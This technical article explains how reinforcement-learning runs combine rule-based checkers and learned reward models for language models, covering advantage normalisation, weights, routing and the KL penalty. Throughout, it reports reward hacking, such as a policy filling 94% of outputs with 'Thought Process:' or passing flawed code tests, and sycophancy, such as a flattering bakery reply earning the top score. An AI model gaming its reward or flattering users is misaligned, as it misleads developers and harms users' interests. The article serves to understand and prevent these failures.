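# Combining checkers and reward models in one reinforcement-learning run, and keeping the learned reward from being exploited

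## Checkers, reward models and the update that trains on them

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model writes responses to prompts, receives a numerical score, or reward, for each, and is updated to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. It usually comes after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. The reward has two main sources. A checker is a program that scores a response by a fixed rule, such as matching a known answer or running tests on submitted code. A reward model is a second neural network that scores a response by predicting its quality, usually after learning from comparisons which responses people prefer. A mixed run uses both to train a single model.

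The two lines of work began separately. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, against a reward model fitted to human rankings. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) gave training on checker scores its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Many RLVR papers therefore use "verifier" to mean checker.

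A training run might include a prompt that asks how long a train journey lasts if the train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 12:40. This prompt is checkable because the developer has stored the answer, "3 hours". Another prompt might come from someone who wants to put their savings into opening a bakery and asks whether that is a good idea. This one is open-ended, with no reference answer and no test. For both prompts, the training code starts by sampling several responses from the model being trained, called the policy. The policy is a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x, written π_θ(y | x), where θ stands for the model's weights. This example uses four responses per prompt; DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, sampled 16 per question for the reasoning model it described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

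### Scoring the train question

A math checker finds the final answer in the response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the stored answer. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Developers tell the model to write its answer in a fixed place, such as inside a box, so that it is easy to find. For programming problems, the checker runs the code against test cases.

Each of these steps can go wrong. In math, the most common fault is rejecting a right answer because it is written in an unexpected form. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular math checkers. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but on average they recognised only 86% of right answers. In one of the paper's examples, the rejected answer was "180 minutes" and the reference was "3 hours". *TinyV* (2025) lists a rejected answer, "f(x)=2x",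 that differs from the reference, "f(x) = 2 x", only in spacing.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured how often checkers reject correct answers. Xin rewrote correct answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so every rejection was an error and no human had to judge it. Four checker set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. In the default configuration of one widely used library, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause one. Huang and colleagues found that such errors become more frequent as the policy improves, because stronger models solve harder problems whose answers the rules handle badly.

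Wrong acceptances are rarer in math, but they happen. One of the checkers in Xin's audit allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so it accepted 10,001 for 10,000 and every larger answer it checked that was off by one. Tests for code accept wrong answers more often. *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's 2026 review of 58 studies, includes a result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an attacker allowed repeated attempts found a patch that was known to be incorrect but still passed the tests. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the error rate matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger the error. Random errors mostly slow learning, but a wrong acceptance that the policy can produce at will may stall or ruin the run.

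### Scoring the bakery question

Nothing stored on disk can settle whether a reply about the bakery is good, so the developer needs a reward model. To build one, labellers read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better. The standard way to turn such marks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it step by step. If the network gives response y the score r(x, y), the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the chosen response y_c to the rejected one y_r is

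$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the chosen reply scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 1, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31 and the correction to the network's weights would be larger. The network is normally a language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of a next word. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts and had labellers rank four to nine responses to each, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

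This loss rewards the network for predicting the labeller's preference, whether or not the preferred response is correct, and labellers are an imperfect guide. Those who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on their choices predicted the same labellers' preferences with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labellers outside the training set with 69.6%. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A reward model that fits such labels well will score confident errors highly. The labeller can also be a language model. For the helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-V3 supplied the judgments behind 66,000 pairs.

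The reward model's score also has no fixed zero point, because adding 5 to the score of every response leaves the differences between scores, and therefore the loss, unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, advises against reading the score as an absolute measure of a response's worth for this reason. A 1 on the train question means that the answer matched, while a 1.2 on the bakery question means only that the network predicts a labeller would prefer this reply to one with a lower score.

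A generative reward model is a language model that writes a judgment of the response before scoring it. Developers often give it a rubric, a list of criteria for the prompt, such as whether the response includes a question about how many months of rent the savings would cover.

### From scores to an update

A score alone does not tell the training code whether to make a response more or less likely; for that it needs something to compare with. The advantage supplies the comparison. It measures how much better a response scored than expected. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm in *DeepSeek-R1*, takes the expectation from the other responses to the same prompt. If the G responses to a prompt earn rewards r_1 to r_G, with mean μ and standard deviation s, the advantage of response i is

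$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \mu)^2}$$

Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation in this way is called group normalisation. Suppose two of the four answers to the train question are "3 hours", one is "180 minutes" and one is "2 hours", and the checker can't convert units. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The table shows these results beside those for four replies about the bakery, which have made-up reward-model scores (mean 1.0, standard deviation 0.94).

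| Prompt | Response | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | "3 hours" | 1 | +1.00 |
| Train | "3 hours", by another route | 1 | +1.00 |
| Train | "180 minutes" | 0 | −1.00 |
| Train | "2 hours" | 0 | −1.00 |
| Bakery | Warm praise for the plan, no figures | 2.1 | +1.18 |
| Bakery | Questions about rent, costs and reserves | 1.7 | +0.75 |
| Bakery | General list of pros and cons | 0.4 | −0.64 |
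| Bakery | A one-line "no" | −0.2 | −1.28 |

The update then changes the weights to make responses with positive advantage more probable and those with negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. GRPO also clips the update, which limits how far one round of training can move a response's probability from its value at sampling time. The cycle then repeats with new prompts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the variant DeepSeek trained with rewards from checkers alone, went through 10,400 steps with 512 responses in each.

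The correct "180 minutes" gets the same negative advantage as the wrong "2 hours". A checker that could convert units would have given rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, with advantages of +0.58 for each right answer and −1.73 for the wrong one. If all four responses earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. Dividing by each group's spread also brings checker scores and reward-model scores to a similar size, whatever their original scales, which has side effects when one batch contains both.

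Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm used to train InstructGPT, differs mainly in that it gets the expectation from an additional network, the value model, which it trains to predict the reward still to come.

### The penalty for moving away

Left to maximise reward alone, the policy can move anywhere the score leads it. Most RLHF recipes, and some RLVR ones, therefore add a cost for moving away from a reference model, a stored copy of the policy that usually dates from before reinforcement learning began. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, give the common objective, which is equivalent to

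$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

The outer average runs over the prompts in the training set 𝒟. The first term inside it is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is the KL penalty, which is the coefficient β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference model. This divergence is the average, over the policy's responses, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree completely and grows as they diverge. If the policy makes a response ten times as likely as the reference model does, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the penalty for that response is 0.23 units of reward. The policy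 that best balances reward against the penalty has an exact formula.

Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. It is imprecise because it measures only how far the model has moved from the reference model. A response that has become ten times as likely incurs the same penalty whether training favoured it for being right or for being flattering. Developers also set the penalty's coefficient, β, very differently. In *DeepSeek-R1* β was 0.001, and the company replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty kept the model close to its own recent versions but did not keep it close to the starting point over the whole run.

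### Reward hacking, sycophancy and drift

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the grader, a language model, over-rewarded phrases that sound like the opening of an argument. By the end, 94% of the policy's outputs were the words "Thought Process:". A policy can also hack a checker, for example by learning to write a program that passes flawed tests but does not work.

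Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. The top-scoring bakery reply in the table is an example. It can arise in two ways that call for different remedies. The reward model may score flattery higher than labellers' preferences justify, in which case the policy is exploiting an error and better preference data should help. Or labellers may like being agreed with, in which case even a perfectly accurate reward model would reward sycophancy, and more labels of the same kind would only make it do so more reliably.

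Drift is a change in the policy's behaviour during training that no reward was meant to cause. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers in the required format, but not for reasoning in a particular language, and the model began to mix English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning. For the successor model, DeepSeek added a reward based on the share of words in the target language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

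### Why a developer wants both in one run

Training on checkers alone would avoid these faults in the learned part of a mixed run (the share scored by a reward model), but checkers cover few of the things people ask for. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified about 1.1 million conversations on consumer accounts up to June 2025. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up about 77% of use. Computer programming accounted for 4.2% of messages and mathematical calculation for 3%. The same three uses still led in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026).

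These figures somewhat overstate the gap, because a program could check the answers to some requests for information. The data also leave out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and so probably understate technical use, as OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges. Even so, advice and drafting make up too much of a general assistant's work to leave untrained.

The other reason is that training on one kind of task can damage others. InstructGPT got worse at several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation during RLHF. Its developers called this loss an alignment tax and reversed most of it by mixing in updates on ordinary pretraining text. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the opposite imbalance, becoming strong at mathematics and code but staying weak at writing and open-domain questions.

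The largest *Tülu 3* model, with 405 billion parameters, was trained in successive stages. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 63.4 after learning from example answers, 59.9 after training on preferences, and 67.3 after training with checkers. The preference stage used a method that learns directly from pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. The checker stage lowered the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 97.2 to 95.9. A change of about one point in a single model may be noise, but the earlier drop on MATH is harder to dismiss. When stages follow one another, each can undo part of what came before, and the developer finds out afterwards. If both kinds of prompt are in the same run, a loss on either lowers the reward while there is still training left to correct it.

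## How one run combines two kinds of reward: routing, scaling and weights

In a mixed run, a single update adds up signals from a checker that returns 0 or 1 and a reward model whose scores have no fixed zero. How the code adds them determines the reward model's influence on the update, which often differs from what the developer would expect from the settings.

### One training step

Each prompt in the training set carries a source label, such as "math" or "chat". The router is the code that reads this label and sends the prompt's responses to a checker, a reward model or both. With GRPO, one step goes as follows:

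```
batch = draw(512 checkable prompts, 512 open-ended prompts)
for prompt in batch:
    responses  = policy.sample(prompt, n=G)
    scorer     = router[prompt.source]
    rewards    = [scorer(prompt, y) for y in responses]
    advantages = (rewards - mean(rewards)) / (std(rewards) + eps)
    advantages = weight[prompt.source] * advantages
update the policy on all responses and advantages, with the KL penalty
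```

The constant `eps`, often one millionth, only prevents division by zero. The train question would be labeled "math" and the bakery question "chat". After the loop, the update uses only the advantages and treats them the same way whichever scorer a response went to.

Open-source training libraries implement the router in slightly different ways. In TRL, a widely used library, every scoring function receives every response and its task label, as described in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation. A function returns "None" where it does not apply, and the trainer ignores that entry. In verl, another library, a single scoring function receives the label and uses it to choose the scoring method. Ding's *Reward Loop* explains how that function can call a rule, a generative reward model or a combination.

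### Mixing between prompts and within a prompt

The pseudocode gives each prompt one scorer, so the run mixes the two kinds of reward across prompts. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tests a simple case of this, in which a rule scores the math half of the prompts and a reward model scores the chat half. *Omni-Thinker* (2025) uses checkers where the task allows it. For dialogue and writing, it has a language model compare responses and return a win, a tie or a loss.

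A developer can also mix within a prompt, by giving the same response both scores and adding them:

$$r_i = c_i + w\,m_i$$

Here c is the checker's score, m is the reward model's score and w is a weight. Adding the scores makes sense for, say, a math solution that should be both correct and readable, but *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) reports that plain addition often destabilises training. Scorers that grade different prompts can conflict only in how they change the shared network, while scorers that grade the same prompt can also favour different responses.

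### What the range of scores does

Some trainers subtract the group's mean but don't divide by its standard deviation, so the advantages stay on the scorer's scale. The train question, with two right answers out of four, gives advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. The bakery replies from the earlier table, which scored between −0.2 and 2.1, give advantages from −1.2 to +1.1. The average squared advantage is 0.25 for the train group and 0.875 for the bakery group, so by that measure the bakery group has 3.5 times as much influence on the update, even though no one chose that ratio. Hugging Face warns that without the division, the size of an update depends directly on the raw reward scale and on what is in the batch.

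In *GoLongRL*, Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on nine long-document tasks, each with its own rule-based metric. They computed the average size of the advantages for each task, then how much that average varied across tasks as a fraction of the mean. The variation was 0.54 without the division and 0.34 with it.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to call software tools, using a correctness reward that ran from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. After ordinary GRPO, 76% of the model's outputs had the correct format. After GRPO without the division, the average over five runs was 0%, although the correctness reward rose higher in training than under ordinary GRPO. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. A simpler possible explanation is the sixfold difference in range between the two rewards, which would produce the same pattern.

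Group normalisation removes the range altogether. Take the train question again, next to an open-ended prompt whose four responses the reward model can hardly tell apart:

| Scorer | Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Reward model | 3.1, 3.0, 2.9, 3.0 | 0.07 | +1.41, 0, −1.41, 0 |

In both rows the squared advantages average exactly 1, as in every group whose rewards are not all equal. A reward difference of 0.1 between two open-ended replies therefore influences the update as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer, even though 0.1 may be well within the reward model's error.

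*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes this in terms of signal and noise. If a score is the true quality f plus an error with variance τ², the trainer divides by roughly the square root of Var(f) + τ². If true quality within a group has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the errors supply 0.01 / (0.0025 + 0.01), or 80%, of the variance in the advantages. Skipping the division leaves that share unchanged and only reduces the group's weight relative to groups in which the replies really differ.

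In the paper's experiment with open-ended prompts scored by a Bradley-Terry reward model, removing the division raised the policy's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares responses. Removing it made little difference on math problems with rewards of 0 or 1.

That contrast comes from the range of possible standard deviations. With eight responses and at least one right and one wrong, the standard deviation of a 0/1 reward must lie between 0.33 and 0.5. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which trains language models to recommend items, shows that dividing by it can therefore change the relative size of advantages by a factor of at most 1.51. Fractional rewards have no such bound. In the paper's setting, an item that one of 40 responders had named could earn the same advantage as an item that all 40 had named. The paper calls this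 amplification a worst case. One run with such rewards diverged, but a later run that also controlled length trained normally.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) supports this with a lower bound on the error of a prompt's estimated update under group normalisation. The bound doubles whenever the variance of the rewards halves. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes how this can lead to exploitation in image generation, where reward models often give near-identical scores to similar images. The policy optimised for small differences that normalisation had magnified, and ended up exploiting the reward model's flaws. Chat replies to one prompt may also be close in quality, especially late in training, so the same mechanism should apply to text, though the size of the effect may differ.

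### Where a weight limit must act

A developer who distrusts the reward model may decide to count its scores at a tenth of their value. If the reward model is a prompt's only scorer, this does nothing. Multiplying every reward in a group by w multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by w as well:

$$\frac{w r_i - w\mu}{w s} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

The scores 0.31, 0.30, 0.29 and 0.30 give the same advantages as 3.1, 3.0, 2.9 and 3.0. Dividing the reward model's output by a constant such as 20 doesn't change the advantages either. This mistake is easy to make because libraries offer reward weights as a setting. TRL multiplies the raw scores by these weights before summing and normalising the results, so for prompts with a single scorer the weights have no effect unless the developer also changes the default scaling.

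Within a prompt, the weight affects the advantages only when the checker's scores differ. Suppose w = 0.1, with the reward-model scores from the table. If the checker gives 1, 1, 0 and 0, the total rewards are 1.31, 1.30, 0.29 and 0.30, and the advantages are +1.01, +0.99, −1.01 and −0.99. The reward model has little effect on the advantages, as intended. If all four responses are correct, the checker's scores and the weight both cancel, and the advantages are +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. The reward model alone now determines the advantages. The same happens when all four responses are wrong, and the policy then learns to prefer the wrong answer that the reward model scores highest.

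In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on household tasks in a text-based game, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. Agents also received a small bonus for correctly predicting what they would observe next. In groups where every attempt failed, the bonus supplied most of the variation in reward, and dividing by the standard deviation amplified it. The policy learned to make its predictions almost perfect, but its success rate fell almost to zero. Final success rates were 1%, 0% and 1% with bonus weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. When Wang removed only the division, performance returned to the level of training without the bonus. A fixed rule scored the predictions, so this is evidence about the arithmetic and not about reward models. It also comes from a single author, but the algebra predicts the result and Wang's test without the division supports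 it.

A limit works only if it is applied after the division or replaces it. The simplest version is the `weight` line in the pseudocode, which multiplies the finished advantages. Multiplying the whole loss for open-ended prompts has a similar effect, but it also weakens the KL penalty on those prompts, where the developer probably wants it most.

Another option is to draw fewer open-ended prompts. Using 51 prompts at full strength gives the same average push as 512 at a tenth, and saves the cost of sampling and scoring the rest. But the smaller sample makes the learned part's contribution about three times as noisy. Finally, the trainer can use a different divisor. This table shows what each choice does for prompts with one scorer:

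| The trainer divides by the standard deviation of | Near-ties magnified to full size? | Wide-ranging source dominates? | Weight on the raw reward works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group | Yes | No | No |
| Each source or task | No | No | No |
| The whole batch | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing (no division) | No | Yes | Yes |

No row is ideal by itself. Dividing by source avoids both magnifying near-ties and letting one scale dominate, but a weight on the raw reward cancels out there too, so a developer who chooses it has to put the limit on the advantages instead.

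### Normalising each reward or task separately

GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, deals with several rewards on one response. It normalises each reward within the group first, then multiplies each set of advantages by its weight and adds them up:

$$A_i = w_1\,\frac{r_{1,i}-\mu_1}{s_1} + \dots + w_n\,\frac{r_{n,i}-\mu_n}{s_n}$$

A last step rescales the sums over the whole batch without changing their proportions. GDPO was originally meant to preserve information that ordinary GRPO loses. Suppose a group has two responses, two rewards are each worth 0 or 1, and one response earns neither. Ordinary GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1 whether the other response earns one reward or both. GDPO gives −2 and +2 when it earns both.

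For a mixed run, GDPO's more useful property is that it preserves the reward model's weight. When all four responses are correct and w = 0.1, the response the reward model scores highest gets an advantage of +0.14 under GDPO, compared with +1.41 under ordinary GRPO. When the checker's scores differ, the two correct responses get +1.14 and +1.00 under GDPO, compared with +1.01 and +0.99 under ordinary GRPO. The reward model then has slightly more influence than under ordinary GRPO, but never more than its weight allows. However, GDPO does not reduce noise in the reward model's scores. If each prompt has only one scorer, GDPO still turns a near-tie into a full-sized signal, which only the weight limits.

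In tests with rule-based rewards, Liu and colleagues found that GDPO usually did better than GRPO. On AIME, a set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 29.4% accuracy with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, both under a penalty for long answers. To test the weights, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model for correctness and for keeping within 4,000 tokens, and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and then 0.25. The share of overlong answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points down to 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25. The length reward was much easier to earn, so the policy kept earning it even when it counted for less. Flattery may also be easier to learn than good advice. If so, a moderate weight limit could delay flattery without reducing it in the end.

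Other methods normalise by task. GoLongRL keeps each group's own mean but takes one divisor for all prompts of a task, the root mean square of their standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{s_{\text{task}}}, \qquad s_{\text{task}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}s_u^2}$$

where U is the set of that task's prompts in the batch. Suppose that the open-ended part of a batch consists of the bakery group, with a standard deviation of 0.94, and the near-tied group, with one of 0.07. The shared divisor is 0.66. The best bakery reply gets +1.66, and the best of the near-tied replies gets +0.15 where group normalisation gave it +1.41. The reward model can still push hard, but only where it sees a clear difference.

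With this divisor, the variation in advantage size across GoLongRL's nine tasks fell to 0.18. Together with a correction for difficulty, the divisor raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on long-document tests from 62.2 to 63.0. *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025) compared divisors more directly, using equal numbers of prompts from each task. The average score was 56.9 with group-level division, 57.5 with a batch-wide standard deviation and 58.6 with a separate standard deviation for each task. In *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026), removing both balanced sampling and task-level division lowered the average from 57.6 to 56.1. These gains are small but consistent in direction. However, all three papers cover training on long documents, and at least one, GoLongRL, uses no reward model, so the case for a separate divisor in a mixed run depends more on the arithmetic than on these scores.

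Two later variants show that the choice is still unsettled. *CorrGRPO* (2026) still sums the rewards, but divides by a term based on how they correlate instead of by the sum's standard deviation, so that a reward with a wide range cannot dominate the divisor. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) standardises its auxiliary rewards over the batch before adding them with a weight of 0.1. This is the right order, but the weight would still cancel if the trainer then normalised a group in which the only reward that varied was an auxiliary one.

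Prompts with equally large advantages can still produce updates of different sizes. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained models with ordinary GRPO on equal numbers of prompts from four tasks. They measured each task's gradient, which is the change to the network's weights computed from the task's responses. The squared size of the gradient for programming was up to 15 times that for math, yet programming was among the tasks that improved least. Differences in advantages, rewards and response length did not explain the gap. All four tasks had checkers, so the study did not measure gradients for reward-model prompts, but it shows that developers must measure the gradient from those prompts to know how much the learned reward contributes.

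### The balance shifts during training

A batch that starts out evenly split does not stay so. Uniform groups, in which every response earns the same score, teach nothing, and only checkable prompts produce many of them. A reward model's scores are decimal numbers that almost never tie exactly, so nearly every open-ended group keeps contributing. If a fraction u of the checkable groups is uniform, the learned part's share of the groups that still teach anything is

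$$\frac{n_{\text{open}}}{n_{\text{open}} + (1-u)\,n_{\text{check}}}$$

With 512 prompts of each kind:

| Uniform checkable groups | Checkable groups still teaching | Learned part's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 512 | 50% |
| 42% | 297 | 63% |
| 60% | 205 | 71% |
| 90% | 51 | 91% |

The second row is a realistic starting point. When Lv and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt from a 4-billion-parameter model, it solved about 31% of their prompts every time and 11% never. Training then raises the share solved every time. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G responses is all correct or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For 16 responses, that is close to zero at p = 0.5, 19% at p = 0.9 and 61% at p = 0.97. So as the policy gets better at checkable problems, more of the remaining updates come from the reward model. The policy's weaknesses on open-ended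 prompts can also grow over more steps.

The balance also depends on how the trainer handles uniform groups. If it leaves them in the batch, the learned reward contributes as much to the update as before, and only the checker's contribution shrinks. Some trainers instead discard uniform groups and draw new prompts until the batch is full. If half the prompts drawn are checkable and 60% of their groups are uniform, a refilled batch of 1,024 groups would hold about 731 open-ended groups and 293 checkable ones, so the learned reward's contribution would also grow in absolute terms.

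*Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the same skew between kinds of puzzle and introduces a sampler to correct it. The sampler estimates how often each task produces uniform groups, in which every answer gets the same reward. It draws proportionally more prompts from the tasks that lose the most groups this way, and resamples until the usable groups match the intended mix or it reaches a resampling limit. Combined with task weights that favour lagging tasks, the sampler raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 to 28 percentage points over ordinary GRPO. Every task had a checker, and the paper leaves training without checkable answers as an open question.

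In a mixed run, the correction could require much more sampling. If 60% of checkable groups are uniform, the trainer would need to sample about 1,280 checkable prompts to get 512 useful ones, and at 90% it would need more than 5,000. Harder problems would help, if the developer has them. It takes less compute to lower the weight on the learned part's advantages as more checkable groups become uniform, to 0.4 in the 60% case. TRL logs the fraction of samples in groups whose rewards are all the same, but the developer needs that fraction for each source, because a figure for the whole batch would obscure the change in the checkable part.

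When all the answers to a prompt get the same checker score, as in the example with four correct answers, the reward model alone determines their advantages, and ordinary GRPO still applies those advantages at full strength. Influence can also shift between two rule-based rewards. *SAW* (2026) describes a tool-use run with equal weights throughout, in which the correctness reward levelled off early while the format reward kept changing.

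### When the router is wrong

All of this depends on the router sending each response to the right scorer. A simple label mismatch can prevent that. The multi-task example in Hugging Face's documentation labels its programming prompts "code", but the scoring function for programs checks for the label "coding". Both of the example's scoring functions return "None" for those prompts, so half of the dataset gets no reward.

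Sending a checkable prompt to the reward model is harder to notice than sending an open-ended prompt to a checker. When an open-ended prompt goes to a checker, nearly every response fails to match and scores 0, so the group is uniform and its compute is wasted. Developers can find this problem by logging uniform groups by source. If the train question goes to the reward model, the scores differ and the advantages are of normal size, so nothing looks wrong. But the policy may learn that a fluent explanation ending in "2 hours" scores higher than a bare "3 hours". Developers therefore have more reason to look for checkable prompts among those labelled open-ended than for open-ended prompts among those labelled checkable.

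Many prompts are partly checkable and partly open-ended. Suppose the would-be baker asks how many months 40,000 euros would last at 2,500 a month, and whether to go ahead. Only the first question has a single correct answer, 16. A checker alone would give full marks to any reply containing that number, even if the advice was reckless, while a reward model alone might miss an arithmetic error in a persuasive reply. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) splits such prompts into parts. Code checks hard limits such as length, counts and forbidden strings, a rubric covers the prompt's particular requirements, and a global score rates the reply as a whole.

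Adding these parts brings back the problems of weighting. One alternative is to make one reward conditional on another. In the length experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only for correct answers. Under GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. For the baker's question, the reward model's score would count only if the reply contained the right number of months, and a reply with the wrong number would get 0. Because a reward model's zero is arbitrary, a correct reply could score −0.2 and rank below an incorrect one, so the developer has to map the scores onto a positive range first.

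A checker may also fail outright, for instance because it cannot parse an answer. The code can then give a score of 0, drop the response or fall back on a language-model judge. Giving a 0 is easy, but under group normalisation it can push the policy strongly away from a good response. In Ding's example code, a response scores 0 if the program cannot read the judge's verdict. If three responses score 8 out of 10 and the verdict on an equally good fourth is unreadable, the advantages are +0.58 for each of the first three and −1.73 for the fourth.

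Falling back on a judge gives credit to correct answers like "180 minutes", but the judge must use the checker's scale. Suppose the checker gives three answers 1, 1 and 0, and a judge that marks out of ten gives the fourth a 7. The advantages are then −0.45, −0.45, −0.81 and +1.71, so the update makes the two answers that the checker marked correct less likely.

Even on a common scale, the fallback reduces one kind of error but adds another. Suppose half of 1,000 responses are right, and the checker accepts 86% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones, so it rejects 70 right answers. If every rejected response then goes to a judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, only about 4 right answers are lost, but 25 wrong ones pass. Gupta and Joshi's point about learnable errors applies here because the fallback depends on what the policy writes, whereas a prompt's label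 is fixed before training starts. If the judge is easier to satisfy than the checker, the policy can learn to write answers that the checker cannot parse.

A judge that compares the response with the stored answer leaves less room for exploitation than one that rates general quality. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) trains models to predict only whether a response is equivalent to the reference, for math, logic and science questions with free-form answers. It also helps to use the judge only when parsing fails, not after every rejection, and then to send it the whole group so that all the responses face the same standard. If the share of responses that reach the judge climbs during training, the policy may be exploiting a judge that is more lenient than the checker.

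## What theory says a KL penalty and a weight limit can guarantee

A weight limit reduces the reward model's contribution to the update, and a KL penalty penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model. In the idealised case where training runs to completion and can set the probability of every response freely, the effect of both measures can be summarised by one number, and an exact formula gives the resulting policy.

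### The optimum and its cap

Take a single prompt, a reward r(y) for each response y, and a weight w on that reward. The penalised objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[w\,r(y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{w r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

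where Z is the normalising constant, the average of exp(w r/β) over the reference model's responses. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore π\*. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) adds that this optimum is unique and leaves a non-zero probability on every response the reference model could write.

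For two responses to the same prompt, Z cancels. *GARDO* (2025), which concerns image generators, uses the resulting ratio to explain reward hacking:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\Big(\frac{w\,(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}{\beta}\Big)$$

In the bakery example, warm praise scored 2.1 and the reply with questions about rent scored 1.7. If the reference model writes both equally often, then with w = 1 and β = 0.1 the optimal policy writes the praise e⁴, or about 55, times as often as the questions. Cutting w to 0.1 reduces that factor to about 1.5, and so does raising β to 1. Only the ratio w/β matters, so here limiting the weight has the same effect as raising the KL coefficient. Multiplying the whole loss for open-ended prompts by 0.1 doesn't change the optimum, because it scales the reward and the penalty equally.

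The formula also caps how far any response can rise. If the scores span a range R, Z is at least exp(w r_min/β), so

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \le e^{wR/\beta}$$

With wR = 1 and β = 0.1, no response becomes more than about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference model. This cap is loose, so a trick that the reference model uses once in 100,000 replies could still appear in 18% of the trained model's replies, if replies that use it earn the top score and all others earn the bottom score. With β = 0.001, the value in *DeepSeek-R1*, the cap has 435 digits and sets no practical limit.

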